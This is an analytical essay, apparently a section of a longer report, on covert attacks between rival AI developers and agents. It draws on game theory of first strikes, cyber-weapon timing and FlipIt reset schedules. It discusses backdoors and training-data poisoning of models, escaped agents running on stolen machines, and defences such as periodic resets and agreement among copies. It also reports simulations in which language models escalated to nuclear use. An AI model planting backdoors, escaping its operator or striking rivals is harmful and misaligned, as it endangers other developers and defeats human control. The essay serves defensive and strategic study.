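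A hostile operator could alter its logs before sharing them. Operators could reduce this risk by sending an outside body a short digital fingerprint of each day's log. The fingerprint doesn't reveal what is in the log, but if anyone changes the log later, it will no longer match the fingerprint. Fingerprinting doesn't help with actions the operator never recorded, or with records it falsified before taking the fingerprint.

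Anyone planning a covert attack would want to avoid all of this, and intelligence services would probably demand exemptions. Operators with no hostile plans would also have reasons to evade it. A company that fears being held responsible for what its agents do without instructions may prefer to keep few records, and if it reports an incident, rivals learn where its defences are weak. Dissidents who use agents to publish anonymously have a better reason, since the registry would identify them as well as attackers.

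Developers that others are likely to suspect wrongly have the most to gain from joining, because complete logs could give them an alibi. If enough of them joined, suspicion would fall more heavily on those that stayed out, which might push some reluctant companies to join. This suspicion would put no pressure on an agent that had escaped its operator, and the agent could use its former operator's identifier until somebody cancelled it.

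## Do hidden attacks give rivals a reason to strike first?

Rivals that can't count on deterring a covert attacker may attack first to protect themselves, either preemptively or preventively. Preemption means striking because the rival seems about to strike. For example, a developer might learn that a rival's agents will wipe its servers tonight and disable those agents this afternoon. A preventive attack means striking now because the rival will probably be more dangerous later, even if it has no current plans to attack. A developer might do this by sabotaging a rival whose next model could give that rival an unbeatable lead.

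A first strike can also be open or covert. The victim of an open strike, such as the shutdown of a data centre, notices at once and has a good chance of working out who was responsible. A covert strike, such as poisoned training data, works best if the victim never notices. Secrecy reduces the penalty that the attacker expects for a covert strike. But an attacker that can hide some attacks still risks retaliation for an open strike, unless it has secretly disabled the victim's means of hitting back.

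Covert subversion is poorly suited to preemption. A preemptive strike has to stop an attack that is about to happen, but poisoned text does nothing until the victim trains on it. Stuxnet took months to break centrifuges that Iran then replaced. A covert strike also leaves the rival's own hidden attacks in place, so two developers could poison each other's data, and the one that started first would be no safer for it. Preemption also requires warning, and a rival can prepare a covert attack without troop movements that would reveal it. Covert subversion is better suited to preventive attack, because the attacker has time and wants the rival to fall behind without knowing why.

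### When waiting is worth the risk

Suppose a developer values continued peace with its rival at 100. If the developer strikes first and openly, the fight leaves it with 60. If the rival strikes first, the developer is left with 0. When the chance that the rival attacks is p, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than 60 as long as p is below 0.4.

If the developer could recover from an attack well enough to be left with 20, perhaps by restoring clean copies of its models, waiting would be worth more and the threshold would rise to 0.5. In general, waiting is better while the chance of an attack is below

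(peace − first strike) / (peace − what an attack leaves).

Suspecting a hidden compromise can change both a developer's estimate of the chance of an attack and the threshold for striking first. Suppose the developer puts the chance of an attack at 0.3 and is confident that it could recover, so it waits. It then finds signs that an intruder has been in its backup systems. It now gives recovery an even chance of working, so an attack would leave it with 10 on average, and the threshold falls to 0.44. The intrusion also looks like preparation for an attack. If the developer raises its estimate to 0.45, striking first becomes slightly better than waiting.

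But whoever got into the backups may also have got into the systems the developer would use to strike. If its strike has a one in ten chance of failing and leaving it with 10, striking first is worth only 55. The threshold goes back up to 0.5, so the developer does better to wait.

| What the developer believes | Value of striking first | Left after an attack | Wait if the chance of an attack is below |
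|---|---|---|---|
| It could not recover | 60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| It could recover | 60 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Recovery may fail (even odds) | 60 | 10 | 0.44 |
| Recovery may fail, and so may its own strike (one in ten) | 55 | 10 | 0.50 |

Suspicion may also reduce the value of peace, because a developer that thinks a rival is already ruining its models has less to preserve. If peace were worth 80 instead of 100, the threshold in the last row would drop to 0.36. Suspicion therefore makes a first strike more attractive when the developer doubts its backups or the peace, and less attractive when it doubts its own weapons.

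### Fear on both sides

The rival makes the same calculation, so each side's estimate of the chance of attack depends on how frightened it thinks the other is. In 1960 Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

A few committed aggressors can be enough to start a chain of pre-emptive attacks. Suppose a developer knows only roughly what situation its rival is in, and thinks that 10 per cent of the rivals it might be facing would attack regardless. Another 15 per cent are nervous and would attack if they thought the chance of being attacked was above 0.05. A further 20 per cent would attack above 0.2, and the remaining 55 per cent have the ordinary threshold of 0.4. The committed aggressors alone make the chance of attack 0.1, which is enough to make the nervous group attack. That raises the chance to 0.25, so the next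 group attacks and the chance rises to 0.45. The ordinary majority then attacks too, though nine rivals in ten would have preferred peace. If the majority could recover from an attack and had a threshold of 0.5, it would not attack, and the chance would stay at 0.45.

Rivals that can observe each other can sometimes stop this process by visibly holding back. Hidden attacks make that harder, because a rival that has planted nothing looks the same as one that has planted something nobody has found. Misread evidence can also start the process. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* warns that a state may mistake spying for an attack, or blame its opponent in a confrontation for something a third party did. The intruder in the developer's backups might have been spying, or working for someone other than the rival.

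### A deterrent that may already be broken

Nuclear states can reveal their weapons because a rival can do little to stop them, but cyber weapons have to stay hidden. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) considers what happens when one state secretly hacks the command and communication systems that a rival's nuclear forces depend on.

A target that discovers it has been hacked might launch its missiles while it still can. Most earlier writers on accidental escalation worried about this pressure to "use it or lose it". Gartzke and Lindsay find it plausible, but point out that the target has also learned that it is weaker than it thought, which might persuade it to compromise. They consider a target that discovers nothing to be in more danger, because it keeps relying on a deterrent that no longer works. The attacker knows this and so has little reason to back down in a crisis.

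A victim that doesn't know it has been compromised gains no reason to strike first, but the attacker may gain one, and may have to act quickly. Gartzke and Lindsay describe Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme from the Cold War. According to documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, it included plans to block Soviet communications just before an attack and to send false orders to aircraft and submarines in computer-simulated voices. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that the plan would have been pointless without a simultaneous strike on the weapons themselves, because the Soviet Union would have restored its communications and then expected an attack, leaving the United States no second chance.

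Rival AI systems could be in a similar position. Suppose A and B can each shut down the other's main computing cluster, but neither does because it fears retaliation. A then plants a backdoor in the software that B would use to retaliate. If this raises the value to A of striking first from 60 to 90, A's threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.1. B might remove the backdoor by updating the software any week, so A also has a reason not to wait.

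A would have to be sure that the backdoor would work when needed. Lindsay stresses in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War* how hard it is to gain remote access to nuclear command systems and control them covertly. An attacker with a copy of its rival's software can test a backdoor on that copy, but it can't run a full test on the real system without risking discovery. B could also keep several independent means of retaliation, so that A would have to disable all of them. If A had an 80 per cent chance of defeating each of three systems, independently of the others, it would defeat all three about half the time.

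### Rivals that arm unseen

For a developer considering a preventive attack, p is the chance that its rival is secretly building something that will give the rival a decisive advantage. With the payoffs in the first example, an open attack is worthwhile if p is above 0.4. If a more effective attack left the developer with 80 instead of 60, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and the developer would attack even if its suspicion had almost a four-in-five chance of being wrong. Developers with better weapons need less evidence to attack, so a rival that isn't building anything is at greater risk of being attacked.

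If a rival's build-up were visible, the developer could threaten to attack as soon as it began and otherwise leave the rival alone. When a build-up can be hidden, a rival might hope to finish before anyone notices, and a rival that isn't building up has trouble proving it. Satellites can spot a huge data centre, but not a better training method. A rival that cut its connections to protect itself would also make a build-up harder to rule out.

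*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the dangers of a race to build AI as capable as the best humans at every mental task. If nations believe that the winner could dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to fight before that happens, especially against a rival that will not or cannot make a credible promise not to exploit its future advantage.

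States have felt this temptation before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases are evidence that such fears can become serious, but neither attack took place, which suggests that leaders can also live with them.

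Both would have been open attacks. Covert sabotage is worthwhile at a much lower level of suspicion. Suppose it would halve the chance that the rival gets its decisive system, and that the effort and the risk of exposure together lower the developer's payoff by 5. Doing nothing is worth 100 × (1 − p), while sabotage is worth 100 × (1 − p/2) − 5, so sabotage is the better choice whenever p is above 0.1. An open attack is worthwhile only when p is above 0.4. The rival could reason likewise, and each might end up sabotaging the other even though neither was building anything decisive. The example leaves out how the rival would react if it discovered the sabotage, but it suggests that hidden attacks encourage low-level sabotage more directly than they encourage war.

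### Using a hidden weapon or saving it

An attacker that already has a way into its rival's systems must decide when to use it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes this access with two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the chance that the access will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. Persistence, P, is the same chance if the attacker doesn't use it now. Even unused access can stop working, because the target may find and repair the flaw.

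The attacker knows how much it could gain today but not how much it could gain in later years. Its best policy is to choose a threshold and use the weapon whenever the stakes reach it. Axelrod and Iliev calculate the value of the weapon under such a policy as

V = q × G / [(1 − wP) + q × w × (P − S)],

where q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w is the value today of a gain of 1 a year from now.

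In their example, the attacker rolls a die each year to find out how much is at stake, from 1 to 6. With w at 0.9, persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.4, the weapon is worth 5.47 if the attacker uses it every year for as long as it works. It is worth only 2.94 if the attacker always waits for a 6, because the target will probably have repaired the flaw by then. The best policy is to use it on a 3 or higher, which makes it worth 5.77.

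| Persistence | Stealth | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Use it on any roll |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Use it on a 3 or higher |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | Use it on a 4 or higher |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Use it on a 2 or higher |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Use it on any roll |

An attacker should therefore be patient if using the weapon would reveal it, if the flaw is likely to last, and if rare occasions matter far more than the rest. If the stakes doubled with each number on the die, rising from 1 to 32, an attacker with the weapon in the second row should wait for a 4 instead of a 3.

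Stuxnet seems to fit the model. Axelrod and Iliev judge that its persistence was probably low because it relied on four previously unknown software flaws. It was also stealthy enough to escape detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high. Under the model, these conditions favor early use, and Stuxnet's makers apparently did use it early. This is only modest support for the model, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated the worm's characteristics after they knew how it had been used.

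Many attacks on AI systems also favour early use. A backdoor in a model may last only until the developer replaces the model, so its persistence is low. Poison that makes training runs fail in ordinary-looking ways has high stealth, so an attacker can keep using it. But a flaw that would let an attacker shut down all of a rival's computers once has low stealth and perhaps high persistence, so the attacker should save it for a crisis. Such a flaw could support an open first strike, and rivals can't tell how many of these flaws others have found.

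A defender that improves its security may unintentionally prompt an attacker to strike sooner. If a new scanner reduced a planted backdoor's persistence from 0.9 to 0.4 and its stealth from 0.45 to 0.2, the attacker in the dice example would go from waiting for a 3 to using the backdoor immediately. The defender would do better to scan and repair its models before announcing the scanner. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that other people rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of known flaws in two web browsers over three years, which implies high persistence. AI systems that search for software flaws have probably reduced persistence since then, giving everyone who holds such a weapon less reason to save it.

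### What an open strike exposes

A developer that can't tell who planted a backdoor doesn't know whom to target in an open first strike. Even if it hits the right target, the strike reveals the developer's identity and capabilities, and others it hasn't noticed may be watching.

*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) analyses this last danger. Its problem comes from the "dark forest" argument, named after a science-fiction novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilisation should destroy any other it detects before the other can do the same. Dam replaces civilisations with agents of any kind and assumes that no agent can be sure it knows about all the others. The attribution models of Baliga and colleagues and of Edwards and colleagues instead assume a fixed set of players.

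In Dam's model, an agent that only wants to survive has found one other agent nearby. It can strike that agent, collaborate with it or do neither, and it must stick to its choice. The paper measures each choice by the number of time steps the agent can expect to begin alive. If the agent knows that the other will attack at every later step, and it ignores all other agents, it should strike. In the main example, each attack by the aggressor has a 99 per cent chance of destroying the agent, and each strike by the agent has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the aggressor. Apart from attacks, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each step. Over three steps, it can expect to begin 2.63 alive if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

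Unseen parties could reverse this result. They might attack the agent because it struck, help it if it did nothing, or destroy the aggressor themselves. Dam asks how likely such interference can be before the case for striking is no longer secure. If m is the margin and n is the number of later steps, the threshold is

m / (m + 0.9 × (n − 1)).

With two later steps, the threshold is 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445. If the agent thinks the chance that an unseen party will act is no higher than this, striking is still its best choice, whatever it believes the party would do. Above the threshold, striking may still be best, but doing nothing would be better under some beliefs about the unseen parties.

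| Later steps | Threshold | Threshold if unseen parties never help the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold of 0.039 suggests that an agent with a long future should almost never be confident in a first strike, but this threshold depends heavily on the possibility of help. In the worst case for striking, an unseen helper keeps the agent alive almost indefinitely if it doesn't strike. An agent with 200 steps ahead of it would lose a great deal by missing that help. Without helpers, the threshold is about 0.47 however long the agent's future is. The threshold also rises if unseen parties need longer to respond. With six later steps, it rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if the first response can't arrive until the fifth.

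The results don't favour restraint in general. Dam proves that the threshold is below one half for any of the three choices, so an agent that collaborates or does nothing also relies on assumptions about which other agents exist. In another of the paper's examples, striking protects the agent because it reveals the agent to a weak attacker, which attacks first. A stronger attacker then thinks the agent is less likely to still be there and uses its only attack elsewhere. On average, the agent begins 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, but only 1.97 if it neither strikes nor collaborates.

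*First Attack, Final Offensive* is a single unreviewed preprint, and its figures depend on invented probabilities, so they shouldn't be used as estimates for real AI systems. Its assumption about unseen parties does fit AI agents, since nobody has a full list of the agents active on the internet. Its main example fits covert subversion less well because it assumes the victim knows who the aggressor is, which a real victim might not. That assumption strengthens the case for striking first, but even then the case is secure only if the agent thinks interference is fairly unlikely.

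### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if it sees the rival approaching AI dominance or about to lose control of a very powerful system. If every state knows this, none should make an all-out bid for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

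They order the possible attacks from least to most severe. States would start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data, models or chips so that the finished system performs poorly. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The threat would deter mostly by denial, since the project's owner would lose what it hoped to gain. It also avoids part of the attribution problem, because the saboteur needs to know which project to attack, but not who has been attacking its own.

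Hendrycks and colleagues point out that covert sabotage causes little diplomatic trouble and that the unpredictability of training helps hide it. But they also say that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge" for deterrence to hold, and secrecy conflicts with that requirement. A developer that blames a failed run on bad luck hasn't learned that anyone will stop it, so it fixes what it can and tries again, delayed but not deterred. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that Stuxnet caused a delay of about six months.

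To threaten sabotage, a state would have to show that it could carry it out, and the target could then fix the vulnerability. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore conclude that cyber weapons are better for using than for threatening. A state could say it was ready to sabotage rivals without giving details, but this would be as hard to verify as the claims of strength that Welburn and colleagues studied. A series of unexplained failures might convince rivals that the threat is real, but it might also cause false alarms, and some rivals would want to retaliate.

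A state can show that it has hypersonic missiles without losing the ability to use them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres against these missiles, and that building underground would add years and enormous expense. Hidden sabotage is a weak deterrent by comparison, but it is less likely to start a war than a missile attack on another power's data centre, which is an open first strike with all the usual dangers.

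To reduce the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree on which attacks count as more serious than others, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections to show which projects are harmless. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, so that its owner wouldn't have to reveal secrets. Inspections would probably calm fears of hidden arming better than sabotage would, but the inspected side would have to trust the inspecting AI, which a rival might have subverted.

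Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that mutual sabotage would stay stable for long. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an internationally coordinated halt to the most advanced AI development. In their view, mutual sabotage is stable only if states can see each other's projects clearly and have a good chance of disrupting them. Both conditions probably hold while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep AI models away from terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in. They rate mutual sabotage as carrying a high risk of war, a medium risk of losing control of AI and a low risk of misuse.

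A threat of preventive sabotage can provoke a first strike. A state that expects sabotage can abandon its project, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, but it can also hide the project, finish it faster or disable the saboteur first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the danger of preventive war seriously, but still think that carefully designed deterrence combined with cooperation might be better than a race. These proposals were not written for escaped AI agents. An agent that runs on stolen machines in many places has no data centre to threaten, and might not stop after losing some of its copies.

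### How people and language models behave in a crisis

Little of this theory has been tested. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, complains that much of the writing on cyber operations and nuclear stability rests on unfounded guesses. Schneider (2026) notes that some writers expect uncertainty about hidden weaknesses to cause preemptive strikes, while others expect it to prevent them.

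Schneider had earlier tested these ideas with Schechter and Shaffer, two researchers at the US Naval War College. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), they had 580 people in 115 teams play the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system had a cyber weakness, some received a way to hack the rival's, some had both and some had neither.

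The teams that could hack the rival were more dangerous than those that feared their own weakness. Overconfidence in their hacking ability encouraged them to put nuclear forces on alert and to attack the rival's weapons, which fits the example in which A becomes bolder after it disables B's means of retaliation. Fear of weakness didn't give teams an immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but it did encourage them to let lower-ranking commanders launch the weapons or to automate the decision, which makes an accidental launch more likely. A developer worried about hidden compromise might likewise give its defensive systems more freedom to retaliate on their own.

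Language models have behaved more aggressively than that in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games. On each turn, each model forecast its rival's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 threats or uses of nuclear weapons. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

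In one game of First Strike Fear, a scenario about preemption, Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another game of the same scenario, Claude observed that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. Each result comes from a single game.

Payne also reports that models argued for acting before the balance of power shifted in every game about a rising and a declining state. This is weaker evidence of preventive thinking than it sounds, because the models had read in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again. The effect of deadlines is more informative. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, but only because a rule that simulated accidents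 had escalated its less extreme choices. A developer that tested such a model only without deadlines might wrongly conclude that it would never strike first.

The models had only the information in their prompts and nothing real to lose. Developers have since released newer models. The difference between Payne's models and Schneider's teams may also come from differences in the games rather than in the players. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

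None of these studies tested an unknown attacker. The human teams faced one known state, and each language model faced one known opponent. Payne's accident rule came closest, because it sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and disclosed this only to that model. The other model could always tell who was responsible for the escalation, but not whether it was deliberate. Payne has put the simulation's code online, so other researchers could adapt it to include some attacks that come from a hidden third player or leave no trace until later.

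## Should a rival assume it has already been compromised?

A developer that fears hidden subversion but doesn't want to strike first can assume compromise, which means acting as if someone has already subverted its AI system. For example, it might replace the running system with a clean copy every week, whether or not anything looks wrong. This routine makes sense even if the developer doesn't believe that this week's system is compromised, as long as compromise is fairly likely and hard to notice.

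### A game of hidden takeovers

In *FlipIt*, Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) worked out how often a defender should reset a system when it can't see whether an attacker has taken control. Three of the four researchers worked at RSA, a security company that had suffered a sophisticated break-in. In their game, a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password, a server or an entire network. Either can seize it at any time by paying a fixed cost. The defender does this by resetting the resource, for example by changing the password or reinstalling the server. Neither player sees the other's moves, and a player learns who held the resource only by moving. Each player's net payoff is the share of the time it holds the resource, minus what it spends on moves.

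In the simplest version, each player moves at regular intervals from a random start, so the other can't predict the timing. Let k0 be the cost of a reset and k1 the cost of an attack, both measured in days of control. If k0 is 1, a reset costs as much as holding the resource for one day is worth. If the defender makes a resets per day and the attacker makes b attacks per day, with b no larger than a, the net payoffs are

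defender: 1 − b/(2a) − k0 × a

attacker: b/(2a) − k1 × b.

The term b/(2a) is the attacker's share of the time, because the chance that an attack falls between two given resets is b/a, and an attack at a random moment lasts half of that interval on average.

Each attack therefore gains the attacker 1/(2a) days and costs it k1. If the defender resets more often than every 2 × k1 days, attacks cost more than they gain and the attacker stops, but then the defender would do better by resetting less often. If the defender resets less often than that, each attack gains more than it costs, so the attacker attacks more. An equilibrium therefore requires a = 1/(2k1), where the attacker breaks even. The attacker must also attack at the rate that makes this value of a the defender's best choice, which is b = k0/(2k1²). This equilibrium exists when k0 is smaller than k1, and it gives the defender 1 −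 k0/k1 and the attacker nothing.

With a reset cost of 1 and an attack cost of 4, the defender resets every 8 days and the attacker attacks every 32. The defender holds the resource 87.5 per cent of the time, spends 0.125 a day on resets and nets 0.75 a day. With the costs swapped, the defender holds the resource only 12.5 per cent of the time and nets nothing.

| Reset cost | Attack cost | Days between resets | Days between attacks | Share of time the defender holds it | Defender's net payoff | Net payoff if it can announce its rate |
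|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 33% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 12.5% | 0 | 0.03 |

Frequent resets are a form of deterrence by denial, and they work without detection or attribution. The defender in the first row never learns who attacked it, and three in four of its resets remove no attacker. The defender loses a day's worth of control to each needless reset, but the reset doesn't hurt an innocent party as mistaken retaliation would.

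The attacker in that row still attacks now and then, because if it never did, the defender would stop resetting. In the last column, the defender avoids this problem by announcing its reset rate beforehand and sticking to it. If it resets slightly more often than every 8 days, a rational attacker gives up. Van Dijk and colleagues show that an announced rate can drive the attacker out even when a reset costs up to about 1.87 times as much as an attack. So resetting has to cost less than attacking only if the defender can't commit to a rate.

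Baliga and colleagues found a similar advantage in promising to retaliate, but keeping that promise sometimes meant punishing a suspect that was quite likely innocent. Here, the defender only has to carry out another reset.

### Attackers that learn the schedule

An attacker that breaks into a system may find a record of the last reset. If resets come every 8 days, the attacker can then attack just after each one and keep control almost all the time. To drive out such an attacker with regular resets, the defender in the first row would have to reset more often than every 4 days, which is twice the earlier rate.

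Resetting at random intervals protects the defender better. If a reset is equally likely at every moment, the attacker can't use the time of the last one to predict the next. The defender can still drive the attacker out with a reset every 4 days on average, for a net payoff of 0.75. In simulations, van Dijk and colleagues raised this to about 0.86 by having the defender wait a fixed time plus a random time between resets.

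Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues use this result in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* to criticise the common rule that staff must change their passwords every 90 days. In their example, control of an email account is worth $2 a day, a password reset costs the company $17, and a stolen password costs an attacker between $4 and $30. An attacker that knows the 90-day schedule controls the account almost all the time. If a stolen password costs $30, resetting passwords at random intervals that average 15 days makes the attacker give up.

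A small change in the attacker's costs can abruptly change the best reset schedule. When a stolen password costs the attacker $18, the company does best to reset every 66 days on average and tolerate an attacker that gains about four times as much as the company does. At $20, the company should reset every 10 days, and the attacker leaves. A developer that slightly underestimates a rival's costs could therefore choose a schedule far from the best one.

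AI attackers could probably learn a schedule without anyone telling them. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) trained a program to play the game by trial and error. The program started with no information about its opponent's strategy, and it could find out when the opponent had last moved only by making a move itself. Against an opponent that moved at regular intervals, it learned to move immediately after each of the opponent's moves. Against an opponent that was equally likely to move at any moment, it learned to move at regular intervals, which is the best any player can do.

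### Is it cheaper to reset an AI system than to subvert it?

Bowers and colleagues recommend making resets quick and inexpensive. Wiping a physical computer means reinstalling all its software, but a company can restore a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on shared hardware, from a clean version in a couple of minutes. Restoring a saved copy of an AI model is similar, because it mostly means copying files and restarting. Retraining the model, however, means paying for another long run on many expensive chips. An AI system may resemble the first row of the table or the last, depending on what the attacker has changed.

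| What the attacker changed | What removes the change | Which is probably cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions or memory of a running agent | Restarting the agent from a saved copy | Resetting |
| The model's parameters on the developer's servers | Reloading the saved parameters | Resetting, because the attacker must break in again |
| The training data, before the developer saved a copy | Going back to an earlier model or retraining | Attacking |

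The last case is bad for the defender because a simple backdoor needs only a few hundred poisoned documents. If retraining cost 50 times as much as poisoning, the defender in the game would control its own model 1 per cent of the time and have a net payoff of zero. This may overstate the problem, since developers replace their models regularly for commercial reasons, and the extra cost of treating the next model as a reset might be small. But developers also collect new text from the web for a new training run, so retraining can remove one backdoor and install another.

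A rival may also value control more than a thief would. Bowers and colleagues describe a company with 10,000 keys that open its employees' files. An attacker spends $10,000 to steal all the keys and then earns $4 a year from each, so it takes three months to break even. The company can drive the attacker out by replacing every key slightly more often than that. This costs about $4 a year per key, while leaving a key in an attacker's hands would cost $200 a year.

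The arrangement works because stolen documents are worth far less to the thief than to the company. If a rival gained $40 a year from each key, it would break even in about nine days, and the company would have to spend ten times as much on replacements. A rival AI developer might gain at least as much from subverting a model as the victim loses. In that case the attack cost in the game is low, however much money the attack takes.

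Detection still lets a defender reset less often. If each stolen key had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the theft before the attacker profited, the company in the example could wait 248 days between replacements instead of three months.

Van Dijk and colleagues also mention a version of the game in which resets sometimes fail. If the timing is random and failures are independent, a reset that works half the time is equivalent to one that costs twice as much, because the defender needs two attempts on average for each success. If a reset costs 1, an attack costs 4, and resets work a quarter of the time, the defender is in the same position as if a reset also cost 4.

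If someone poisoned the saved copy first, the failures aren't independent, because every reset reinstalls the same backdoor. A digital fingerprint can prove that nobody has altered the copy since the developer saved it, but not that it was clean at the time. Keeping older copies helps if they go back far enough. An intrusion that stayed hidden for four months, as the May 2026 probing of Hugging Face did, would outlast a set of copies covering only three months. But an old copy lacks recent improvements and may contain security flaws that the developer has since fixed.

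A reset can't reverse some losses, such as the theft of a model or an attack that a developer's subverted system has launched against an innocent company. FlipIt counts every hour of control equally, but a rival may need control only for the hour in which the victim decides whether to retaliate.

### Several targets, tests and insiders

An AI system has many parts, and an attacker may not need to control all of them. *FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extends the game to several resources. It finds that the defender should reset each resource on its own schedule if the attacker needs all of them, but reset them all at the same time if the attacker needs only one.

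With four resources, random timing and equal rates for every move, their formulas give these results:

| What the attacker needs | How the attacker attacks | Defender in control with separate resets | Defender in control with joint resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four resources | All at once | 80% | 50% |
| Any one of them | Each separately | 6% | 20% |

To completely disarm a developer with four independent means of retaliation, a rival must compromise all four, so the developer should reset them at different times. The same developer may need a different schedule for a system in which a flaw in the model, its memory or any of its tools would be enough to corrupt a decision.

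Testing before each reset can save money. Laszka and colleagues describe an extension by Pham and Cid in which players can check whether they control the resource before they move. In the example with costs of 1 and 4, an attacker is present at one reset in four. If the attacker kept to that rate, a perfect test would be worth up to three quarters of the cost of a reset. A test is hardly worth running before a cheap restart, but even an expensive one could be worthwhile before retraining. But the available tests for backdoors are far from perfect, and any backdoor they miss stays in place until something else removes it.

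*BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds an insider who steals or leaks a share of what the defender holds. Resets don't remove the insider. If a careless or bribed insider affects a share g, the defender's net payoff falls from 1 − k0/k1 to 1 − g − k0/k1. With costs k0 = 1 and k1 = 4, the payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.5 if the insider affects a quarter of the resource, and to 0 if the insider affects three quarters.

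Cheaper resets can even leave the defender worse off when the insider steals for its own benefit, because the more securely the defender holds the resource, the more there is to steal. In one case derived from the formulas of Jiao and colleagues, the defender nets 0.47 when an attack costs 1.9 times as much as a reset, but only 0.3 when it costs 5 times as much, because the insider then gains from stealing half the resource. For an AI developer, the insider could be one of its own agents, such as the one that looks after the saved copies, in which case resetting every other agent would achieve little.

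Laszka and colleagues cite experiments in which people played the game FlipIt against computers as evidence that the best timing is hard to find. A developer might do better to let software choose the timing, although a rival could subvert that software too.

### Assuming a breach in everyday security

Some organisations already operate as if intruders are inside their systems. Van Dijk and colleagues quote a senior US National Security Agency official as saying that the agency assumes parts of its systems are already compromised and acts accordingly. Security specialists call this approach "assume breach". It shifts effort from keeping intruders out to limiting what they can do once they are in.

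A zero-trust design applies the same idea to access. Older networks often trusted any request that came from inside. In a zero-trust network, every person, program and machine has to prove its identity for each request and gets access only to what its current task requires. An intruder that takes over one machine can't use it to reach everything else. Bowers and colleagues suggest a related measure, splitting a secret among several servers so that no single server reveals anything about it. An attacker then has to break into all of them, which multiplies the work an attack takes.

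These methods carry over well to AI agents hijacked from outside. A developer can prevent any one agent from both writing and approving a change to its software, or from both managing the saved copies and deciding when to use them. The methods help less against a poisoned model. Zero-trust checks establish which agent is making a request, and an agent with a backdoor passes them because it is the agent it claims to be. Restricting its access limits the damage but can't show whether its judgement is sound.

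### Agreement among copies

A developer can run several copies of an agent and act only on what they agree on. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in 1982 that reaching agreement when f copies are faulty takes at least 3f + 1 copies in total. Faulty copies include those that lie, even if they tell different lies to different copies.

Three copies can't reliably agree on an order if one of them lies. Suppose copy A must pass an order to B and C, but tells B to retaliate and C to wait. When C reports its order to B, B can't tell whether A gave contradictory orders or C is misreporting an honest one. With a fourth copy, the three that received A's order can each report it to the others and follow the majority.

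Some arrangements need fewer copies. If the copies sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, C can show B the order it received, and three copies are enough to expose A. If a trustworthy person counts the copies' votes, 2f + 1 copies are enough, because the sound copies then outnumber the faulty ones.

All of this assumes that most copies are sound, which is plausible if an attacker has to subvert them one by one. If each copy has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, these are the chances that too many will be:

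| Number of copies | Faulty copies the group can tolerate | Chance of failure if each copy's risk is independent | Chance of failure if all share one backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 10% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 10% |

Copies of one model share any backdoor that was in it before copying, so adding more copies doesn't reduce the risk of a backdoor. It may do harm, because ten copies that respond to the same trigger will all give the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like strong evidence that the answer is right.

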